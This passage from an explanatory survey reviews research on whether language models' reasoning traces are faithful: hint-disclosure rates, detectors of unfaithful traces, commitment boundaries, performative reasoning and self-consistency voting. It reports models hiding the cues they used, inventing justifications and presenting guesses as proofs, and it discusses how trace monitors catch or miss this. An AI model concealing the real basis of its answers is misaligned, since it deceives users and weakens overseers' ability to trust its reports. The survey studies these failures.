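OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 2 unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%, when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens. With 64,000 tokens the rate was slightly higher, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer to questions it had declined to answer with the lower limit. When the researchers collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs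 still met the conditions.

In Anthropic's hint study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces disclosed the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer. This doesn't conflict with the low rates that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because they counted strong contradictions among all the question pairs they asked. Their rates mean that the better models rarely contradict themselves this badly on such questions, but are little evidence of how often those models would disclose a cue.

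Some contradictions may also have an innocent explanation. The order of a question might lead the model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for one film, and each trace might accurately reflect what it recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out, but they think it unlikely to explain everything, because the errors follow a lean towards "yes" or "no" and because they could partly predict that lean from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. I find this suggestive, and they describe their evidence as preliminary.

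They found a different problem in hard mathematics. Models sometimes reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the answer as proved. When asked about the same step in a separate run, the models classified it as illogical. This may show that the models hid a guess, but it could also be because models tend to miss their own errors.

### When a task can't be done without the chain

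The strongest case for trusting traces concerns problems that are too hard to solve without them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It points out that a model can read "the answer is A" and use it without writing anything down. But if a clue takes several steps to decipher, the model needs to work through them in the trace, so its use of the clue should be visible there.

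To test this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty to hard maths problems with whole-number answers. One clue, a note from a software project, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The model being tested had failed each problem in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

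METR collected 21,272 traces in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without reasoning in text. Only three plausibly omitted both the model's main steps and any mention of the clue. METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the trace, without the original prompt, and asked whether the model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that had used one and 96.2% of those that hadn't. Even when the model could understand the clue without reasoning in text, o3 detected its use 99% of the time.

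These results are impressive, but the first relies on a loose definition of faithfulness. A trace passed if it showed every major step, even if it gave a false account of where those steps came from. In METR's example of a trace that passes, a model says it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then shows the rest of the calculation. When the test required the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

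The set-up may also have made detection easier. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use them. The traces with clues came from problems the model couldn't solve, while those without came from problems it could. The detector may have picked up on signs of that difference as well as the clues.

False alarms would be a problem if few traces used a forbidden clue. If one in a hundred did, then among 10,000 traces the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 376 of the others, so only about one alarm in five would be right. The detector could still be very useful for choosing which traces to examine more closely.

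METR's conclusion seems right for most of the problems in this report. A model can't easily solve a hard maths problem without showing some of the working it needs. But the hint studies show that it may not mention something it can use without working, such as an answer someone has suggested.

### Detecting unfaithful traces in late 2026

Researchers would like to judge individual traces without planting a cue in each question. FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces with human labels for faithfulness, lets them compare methods for detecting unfaithful traces. Angdembay and colleagues analysed about 1,300 of its traces from four models and found that the labels are closely tied to whether the answer is correct. People had labelled 45% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers.

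Angdembay and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating wrong answers as suspicious scored 0.696, and no automatic measure based on the trace's structure or its effect on the answer scored higher. A test that removes single steps, closely related to early answering, scored 0.349, which means it usually ranked the faithful trace as more suspicious. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while an answer built on a rationalisation depends more on the exact text.

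A language model acting as judge did best, with 0.782. It scored 0.830 on traces with right answers but only 0.679 on those with wrong answers, which include most of the unfaithful traces. These scores measure agreement with human labels, and some of that agreement may come from people and the judge both marking the same implausible text as unfaithful.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a model's internal activity to detect unfaithful reasoning. At each layer, their method identifies the words that this activity makes the model more likely to write. A simple classifier then learns how these words develop differently in faithful and unfaithful traces. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of trace, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, they report an average balanced accuracy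 of 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternatives.

The improvement is large, but the method would still misjudge about one trace in four on a balanced set. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Four of the five datasets come from FaithCoT-Bench, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers.

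Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use a different measure that is much less closely linked to correctness. They identify which earlier steps logically support each step and the answer, then estimate how much the model's predictions depend on those supporting steps (D₂) and how much extra they depend on the rest of the trace (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). For example, the share rises if a step follows from the second line but the model's choice of it also depends heavily on an unrelated first line. On maths and multi-step factual questions, a high share for the answer went with greater uncertainty but had only a weak or inconsistent link to whether the answer was right.

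This measure covers cases that hint tests miss, where a model misrepresents how its own steps depend on each other without any cue. But it counts only dependence on earlier steps, not on the question, so it can miss the effect of cues that hint tests are designed to detect. A professor's opinion in the question, for example, could influence the whole trace without raising the score.

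## Answers that are settled before the reasoning ends

When a model settles on an answer after a few sentences and then keeps writing, the result can be both a stuck chain and a misleading explanation. The later text can elaborate on or defend the answer without affecting it, so the chain is stuck if the answer is wrong. If the text still reads like an open investigation, it is also a misleading account of how the model reached its answer.

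*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised version of this. The model first draws a guess h₀ for the question q. It then writes each token of its reasoning with probability p(token | q, h₀, earlier tokens), so text that agrees with the guess is more likely than text that contradicts it. The paper assumes that models work this way rather than measuring it. To test the assumption, researchers have to find out when an answer becomes fixed and what the text after that point does.

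### Finding the commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They used three open reasoning models on MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA Diamond, and treated each trace as follows:

1. They used early answering, forcing an answer after each sentence.
2. They recorded the answer and the model's confidence, which is the probability of its most likely next token at that point.
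3. They calculated how much the confidence rose with each sentence.
4. They called the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary.

For example, if the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.94 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

Real traces often look like this. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels. The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Google's Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. Gemma therefore wrote more than three quarters of its reasoning after its answer had settled. Much of the text after the boundary consists of hedges and checks.

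The researchers then took gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, changed some of the numbers on one side of the boundary or the other by up to 5, and made the model answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% of cases for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

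The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but when the researchers damaged it, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to recover from. When they damaged the later text, the model still had an intact derivation. Even so, changing half the numbers in the later text altered 28% of the answers. The later text rarely changes the answer when undamaged, but enough wrong numbers in it can change an answer that had already settled.

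Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, along with traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. In the remaining traces, the text before the boundary therefore helped move the model toward the correct answer. But the filter also removes most traces that end in a wrong answer, which we would need to study traps.

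Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images, using a model with 7 billion parameters. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option that the model finally chose took the lead by the midpoint of the trace and never lost it. A lead doesn't show that the answer was settled, though. A quarter of the way through, the average score was 0.285 for the wrong option and 0.266 for the right one. The test also leaves out traces in which a wrong option led for a while and then lost.

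Other evidence suggests that the boundary does not neatly separate useful text from the idle text after it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored every step by how much a small change to its numbers altered the probability of the final answer. More than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, wrote on MATH problems had almost no effect. But these steps were scattered among influential ones, and later steps had more influence on average, possibly because they often restate the result, which a model can copy when it has to answer immediately.

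### Reading an answer before the model writes it

Forcing an answer adds text that the model would not have written. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, also used a probe, a small trained classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. They compared the probe and forced answering with a second language model that read the trace so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model is writing as though the question were still open, which they call performative reasoning.

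They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond and on a corrected version of MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall. On MMLU, the probe was accurate from the start, while the reader took much longer to catch up. On GPQA Diamond, both started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers summarised this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved over the trace:

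| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Both models' reasoning was more performative on the easier questions, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. A score near zero means the gap between probe and reader stayed about the same, not that there was no gap. On GPQA Diamond, the probe was still somewhat ahead.

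Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU show the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the beginning, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the trace brought up the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. So 90% confidence partway through a trace doesn't mean the answer is final.

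Changes of direction in the text carry some information about the model's uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there. Realisations, reconsiderations and backtracking were less than half as common per step in these traces as in the others. But the researchers found no consistent link between when a model wrote such a sentence and when the probe's prediction shifted.

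Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on task difficulty, which seems to conflict with these results. However, they had removed the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which are probably the ones where Boppana and colleagues found the largest gap.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made a similar comparison for nine models on seven tests. At each step, they checked whether the model's internal activity favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. These matched at 61.9% of steps. The researchers classified 58% of the mismatches as cases where the text continues after the answer has settled. Replacing such text with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.

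This measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect a trap. If a model settles on a wrong answer in its first sentence and never mentions the right one, the correct answer appears in neither the internal activity nor the text, and the measure counts every step as agreement between the two.

### The sentences that steer a trace

A chain can also be heading for an answer before the model has worked it out. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this by resampling. For each sentence in a chain, they sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, then compared the distributions of final answers in the two groups. A large difference means that the sentence strongly influences the answer, and they call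 such sentences thought anchors.

Sentences that chose a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the most influence. Calculations had less, probably because the model would usually have done them anyway once it had chosen the plan. The study covered only 20 traces, from a 14-billion-parameter model working on ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits. The potential falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model switches to converting the number to decimal. It calculates 419,430, finds that this takes 19 binary digits, identifies the conflict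 with 20 and eventually explains it.

Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 would miss the jump, because the model has chosen the conversion but not yet done it. Forced answers show when the model can give an answer without further reasoning, which can be later than the point where resampling shows it will probably reach that answer.

The same applies to wrong answers. A bad plan can trap a chain many sentences before the wrong answer exists, and so well before the commitment boundary. The steps in between can still be faithful, because the chain uses them to calculate the wrong answer from the bad plan.

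### Why a stable answer is not a safe place to stop

If the last part of a trace rarely changes the answer, developers could save computation by stopping the model once its answer is stable. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* by forcing answers at many points along each trace and stopping when recent answers agreed. They tried 3,520 versions of the rule on two reasoning models and three sets of maths problems. No version met any of the three standards they had set before the test, the strictest of which allowed a loss of 1 point in accuracy and required a saving of 10% of the tokens.

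On one MATH-500 problem, a 7B model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row when forced to answer before it had finished reasoning. When allowed to finish, it reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 of its MATH-500 traces, the first forced answer to appear three times in a row was correct 50.5% of the time, while the finished traces were correct 90.7% of the time. In 736 traces, the forced answers agreed at some point on an answer that the model later dropped, and 84.2% of these traces ended correctly. So the idealised model, in which the first guess determines everything after it, poorly describes these traces.

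Requiring more agreement helped, but it eliminated most of the savings. A rule that waited for 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, and 10.6% of its stops (216) still returned an answer that the model would have changed if it had continued. In 155 of these, the model would have replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in only 16 it would have replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

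A forced answer can be a placeholder that the model gives only because it has to answer. Two wordings of the request for an answer led to different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. This is also a reason to be cautious about other results that rely on early forced answers.

These findings are compatible with a commitment boundary. Scalena and colleagues located it by looking back over a finished trace, but a stopping rule has to detect it before the final answer is known. Confidence is a better sign of it than repetition, which is a poor one. Mo and colleagues also tested DEER, a method that stops when the model assigns high confidence to a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning. DEER met all three standards. One setting reduced token use by 28.2% and accuracy by 0.33 points, and a stricter one reduced token use by 20.8%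 with no loss of accuracy.

Confidence-based stopping can fail on a new kind of problem. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on MATH-500 to recognise the boundary from internal activity. On MATH-500, one setting kept 98% of gpt-oss-20b's full accuracy while saving 26% of the tokens. On ZebraLogic, accuracy with the probe was as low as 86%, compared with 97% for full traces, and it saved only 6% of the tokens.

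Zhou and colleagues state exactly when stopping helps:

gain from stopping = probability that the forced answer is correct now − potential

The two terms can differ greatly. After the false correction was inserted into traces on MATH-500, the forced answer was correct in only 32.2% of cases, but the potential was 93.6%, so stopping there would have lowered accuracy by more than 61 points. Even a perfect stopping rule with access to the correct answers would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for a 1.5B model and 2.5 points for a 7B model.

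Their results also explain why long reasoning can appear to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. Accuracy among unfinished traces fell after about 2,000 tokens, mainly because traces that were going well tended to finish and leave that group. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, continuing raised forced-answer accuracy for the traces still running by 8.5 points in the smaller model and 20.0 in the larger one.

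### Where the two failures meet

A trace can be trapped, unfaithful, both or neither. The table gives an example of each, using invented answers to the question about binary digits. The examples in the first row assume that the model rarely recovers from the way it began.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Trapped** | The model assumes that every digit takes four binary digits, multiplies 5 by 4 and answers 20. | A user suggests 20. The model adopts this and presents the same multiplication as its reason. |
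| **Correct** | The model converts the number to 419,430, finds that it takes 19 binary digits and answers 19. | The model guesses 19, then writes out a conversion that it did not use. |

The two traces in the first row could be identical word for word.

Strong evidence shows that a model's reasoning trace can be unfaithful even when its answer is correct. Models have followed correct hints without mentioning them and presented illogical steps as proofs of correct answers. Performative reasoning on easy questions is a milder case, since the model may give sound reasons while writing as though it had not yet chosen an answer.

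It is harder to show that a trace is both correct and faithful. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answers developed as it wrote its reasoning, and damaging the text before the commitment boundary often changed gpt-oss-20b's answers. Both results show that the reasoning contributed to the answer, but not that every step accurately described how the model reached it.

The best evidence for traces that are both trapped and faithful comes from planted errors, as when the model in the TV question calculated 6% from an altered percentage. Some of the failed traces in which Chen and colleagues found wrong assumptions are probably natural examples, but they did not test whether those traces were faithful.

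The remaining case, trapped and unfaithful, would combine the two failures. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the closest causal evidence. It tested five small models without reasoning training on questions with two possible answers. On most tasks, a probe of the model's internal activity just before the reasoning began could predict the final answer with a score above 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5). The scores were only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where most of the models gained a lot from reasoning.

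The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards the wrong answer while it was writing. The model sometimes invented a premise to support that answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. An internal lean towards a wrong answer can therefore produce false reasoning. But the researchers created this lean and maintained it at every token, including those of the answer. In the one reasoning model they tried, the same method rarely changed the answer.

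Models can also write reasoning to reach a given answer when asked. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), the given answer was wrong, and some models solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step, such as changing a correct 18 to the required 36. This shows that models can write such reasoning, but not how often they do it without being asked.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a more natural example, in which a user wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and a longer reasoning budget barely helped. One trace briefly considered where the car was parked and then moved on. Before the model gave its recommendation, a tool that describes internal activity in words detected "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. These 15 runs included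 five of the six that ended in "drive", so the early lean did not always decide the answer.

The car-wash traces may be faithful. In them, the model recommends walking because the distance is short, and that may be what led it to its answer. Since the model mostly fails from the start, the problem may also be that its most likely answer is wrong, rather than that an early step trapped the chain.

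Hint tests produce answers that are both wrong and falsely explained. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trains probes to predict, before the reasoning begins, whether a model will rationalise a hinted option. According to Jo, the probes do at least as well as monitors that read the whole trace. This supports the idea that the model can choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. But a cue in the question causes these answers, and the tests don't measure whether the model could still have recovered partway through its reasoning.

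The link from traps to unfaithfulness is therefore an inference from several partial results. To test it directly, researchers would need to take traces that failed without a planted cue, find where the potential collapsed, and check whether the text after that point gives the real reason for the answer. A model that fails to correct itself may be justifying an answer it has already chosen, or it may be reasoning faithfully from a wrong premise.

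## Voting across many chains, and when the vote is wrong

A model that makes a mistake by chance in one chain of reasoning will often avoid it in another. Self-consistency therefore samples many chains and selects the most common final answer. But if the model's chains usually reach the same wrong answer, the vote will select that answer.

### How self-consistency works

Wang and colleagues introduced the method at Google in 2022. It has three steps:

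1. Sample several traces for the same question independently, at a temperature above zero so that they differ.
2. Take the final answer from each trace and ignore the reasoning, faithful or not.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

If five traces on the pen problem end in 28, 26, 28, 44 and 28, the method returns 28. The answer with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

The vote shares estimate the answer distribution, so every route to an answer counts towards its share, like the two routes to 9 in the earlier tree. Wang and colleagues expected voting to help because correct solutions reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Voting works only where this hypothesis about how models fail holds.

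Voting worked well for the large models of 2022. With 40 samples per problem and no extra training, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM and from 60.1% to 78.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The much weaker UL2-20B gained little, from 4.1% to 7.3%, presumably because the right answer was rarely its most common one.

A program must also be able to check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for whole numbers or multiple-choice options, but hard for proofs.

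### Why the vote converges on the modal answer

Suppose a question has m possible answers and we draw K independent samples. Let g be the margin, meaning the probability of the modal answer minus that of the runner-up. Then

P(the vote returns the modal answer) ≥ 1 − (m − 1) exp(−K g² / 2)

The bound follows from a slightly sharper one that Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, use to describe voting as a "mode amplifier". The argument goes like this:

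1. The vote can miss the modal answer only if some rival gets at least as many votes. Let p₁ be the probability of the modal answer and p that of one rival.
2. Each sample raises the modal answer's lead over this rival by one with probability p₁, lowers it by one with probability p, and otherwise leaves it alone. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, puts the chance that the lead is zero or negative after K samples at no more than (1 − (√p₁ − √p)²)ᴷ.
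3. The square (√p₁ − √p)² equals (p₁ − p)² / (√p₁ + √p)². The denominator is at most 2, so the square is at least g²/2, and the chance in step 2 is at most exp(−K g²/2).
4. There are m − 1 rivals, and adding up their chances gives the bound.

The argument does not depend on which answer is correct. Suppose a model gets each of two questions right 35% of the time. On the first question, it gives three wrong answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, and on the second, it gives two with probabilities 0.45 and 0.20. The table shows the chance that a vote is right and the coverage, which is the chance that at least one sample is right. It assumes that ties are broken at random, and the vote figures for 40 and 100 samples use a normal approximation.

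| Samples | Coverage (both questions) | Vote, scattered errors | Vote, concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 73% | 38% | 34% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 73% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 89% | 13% |

The leading answer has a margin of 0.10 on both questions, but on the second it is wrong. Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be right on the first question and more likely to be wrong on the second. We therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy on a single attempt whether voting will help.

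The bound is loose. On the first question, it guarantees nothing until K reaches 220 and requires about 820 samples to guarantee 95% accuracy, although a vote over 100 samples is already right 89% of the time. It correctly shows that the margin matters most, since halving g quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

Coverage, the chance that at least one of K samples is correct, is 1 − 0.65ᴷ on both questions and exceeds 98% at ten samples. On the second question, a large set of samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but that answer will almost certainly lose the vote.

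### The modal ceiling and the correlation ceiling

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) extends this argument from one question to a whole benchmark. As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling and measured it on public logs of repeated sampling.

| Model and test | Samples per problem | Coverage | Vote |
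|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 88% | 45% |

The smallest model got about 27% of MATH-500 right with one sample, so voting helped it a great deal before it reached the ceiling. It gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems on which most samples were wrong but disagreed with one another. Self-consistency relies on this disagreement among wrong answers.

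The paper's title overstates these measurements. More sampling does hurt accuracy on any question where the model's most likely answer is wrong, but the smallest model's overall accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples. The advice on when to stop sampling is also doubtful. Bay and Yearick suggest drawing roughly as many samples as the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. For the question with scattered errors, this comes to 3.8, and a vote of four samples is right only 41% of the time. The number of samples needed depends on the margin, which this rule ignores.

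The second limit, the correlation ceiling, applies to people who want to measure a model's accuracy, and it puts no limit on voting. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are easier than others. If ρ is the correlation between them, then n attempts at a problem carry as much information about the model's average accuracy as this many independent ones:

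effective samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so even 10,000 attempts per problem were equivalent to only about 2.1 independent attempts. With 100 problems and an accuracy of 77%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 2.9 with 10,000. Testing on more problems would reduce the error far more. This assumes that the problems are a sample from a larger set of similar ones. If only those 100 problems matter, extra attempts keep reducing the error.

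Almost all of this correlation came from some problems being harder than others. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the smallest model, its success rate on a given problem hardly changed, and the correlation left within a problem was about 0.0007. This supports the bound's assumption that the samples are independent draws.

Li and Long took a vote across nine traces for each MATH-500 problem and counted how often a wrong answer won. This happened on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On most of these problems, the right answer never appeared. It appeared but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems for each model. These rates may overstate how often voting fails in normal use, because each trace was limited to 1,024 tokens, which could have cut longer solutions short. Nine traces are also too few to identify a model's most common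 answer when the margin is small.

### A vote that lowers accuracy on most questions

For a small model on a hard test, voting can make a correct answer less likely on a typical question while improving the overall score. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two models without reasoning training. Voting "backfires" on a question if a vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample.

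| Model | Questions that backfire | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

The two results fit together because the models are weak. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote over 64 chains is wrong on about 63% of questions. Whenever the most common answer is wrong but the model sometimes gives the right one, voting lowers the chance of a right answer, and the question counts as a backfire. A fall from 5% to zero counts as much as a fall from 45%. The questions that improved gained more on average than the backfires lost. The largest gains were 66 to 70 points, and the largest loss was 47. Voting therefore still gives more correct answers overall, though the gain is small for 64 times the computation.

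An ideal rule would vote only where voting helps. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question, with knowledge of the answers, would add about 10 to 14 points over a single sample. A practical rule based on agreement was no more accurate than voting every time. It drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% when it always used 64 samples. The rule used over a third fewer samples, but agreement didn't separate correct votes from incorrect ones. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B.

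### Why wrong samples agree

Wrong samples could agree for two reasons. The model may tend to give one particular wrong answer to that question, so that independent samples often match. Or the samples in a batch may be more alike than independent samples would be, perhaps because something about that run affected all of them.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, separated the two. In their data, a model had answered each question in several runs, each with many samples. For each run in which the vote was wrong, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model chose each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in the real run.

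In five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on GPQA Diamond and AIME. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different, less controlled collection, so Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure. Letting the preference vary from run to run more than accounted for the gap on AIME. So a preference for one wrong answer is usually enough to explain a wrong consensus, and drawing more samples from the same distribution won't remove it.

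Reasoning makes these preferences stronger. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples from eight open models on five tests, with eight samples per problem. The most informative comparison switched chain-of-thought reasoning on and off within Qwen3-8B and within Qwen3-32B, which rules out differences in size or training data as the cause.

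The study measures how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n of the samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the collision rate is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if there are six wrong samples, four with the answer 20 and two with the answer 18, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. The table shows the average rate on three of the tests.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
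|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |

The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. This might be because a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, and the problems it still gets wrong are ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. One plausible explanation is that reasoning removes the random slips that scatter wrong answers, so the errors that remain are misunderstandings, which tend to recur.

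This did not make voting noticeably less useful. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%, so concentrated errors could harm the vote on far fewer problems. On MATH-500, increasing the number of samples from one to eight added 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to fix, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

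### Leading models on the LSAT

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) gives an example from stronger models. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 questions from ten past LSATs, the admission test for American law schools, five times each. The five leading models, all from 2025, gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 95% of the questions. Ku reports that when these models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times, and calls such errors deterministic.

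The counts are more mixed. The table includes a separate run in which each model answered every question once. The last two columns compare the vote with the first of the five samples.

| Model | Separate single run | First of five | Vote of five | Errors fixed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |
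| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 99 | 48 |

GPT-5's first sample was wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them. Those 18 errors can't have occurred in all five samples, so Ku's description fits the errors that remain after the vote better than the errors in a single sample. However, the first samples may have been worse than usual by chance, which could explain most of the apparent gain from voting. For four of the five leading models, the separate single run scored within 0.2 points of the vote.

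Either way, voting had little room to improve these models' results. The two small distilled models were much less consistent, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 and 4.9 points, though it also turned many right answers into wrong ones.

### How much agreement is enough

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives a condition under which agreement among samples guarantees a correct answer. The condition depends on how widely the model's errors scatter.

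Let c be the probability of the right answer and β that of the most common wrong one. The errors are diffuse at level L if no wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of the total error probability, meaning β ≤ (1 − c)/L. Then a wrong modal answer has probability β, which is at most 1/L, so a modal answer with a probability above 1/L must be right.

For the question with scattered errors, L is 0.65/0.25, or 2.6, so any answer with more than 38% of the vote would have to be right. The correct answer has only 35%, so it wins a large vote but falls short of the share needed for this guarantee. With concentrated errors, L is 1.44 and the threshold rises to 69%. If all the errors fall on one answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees that an answer is right.

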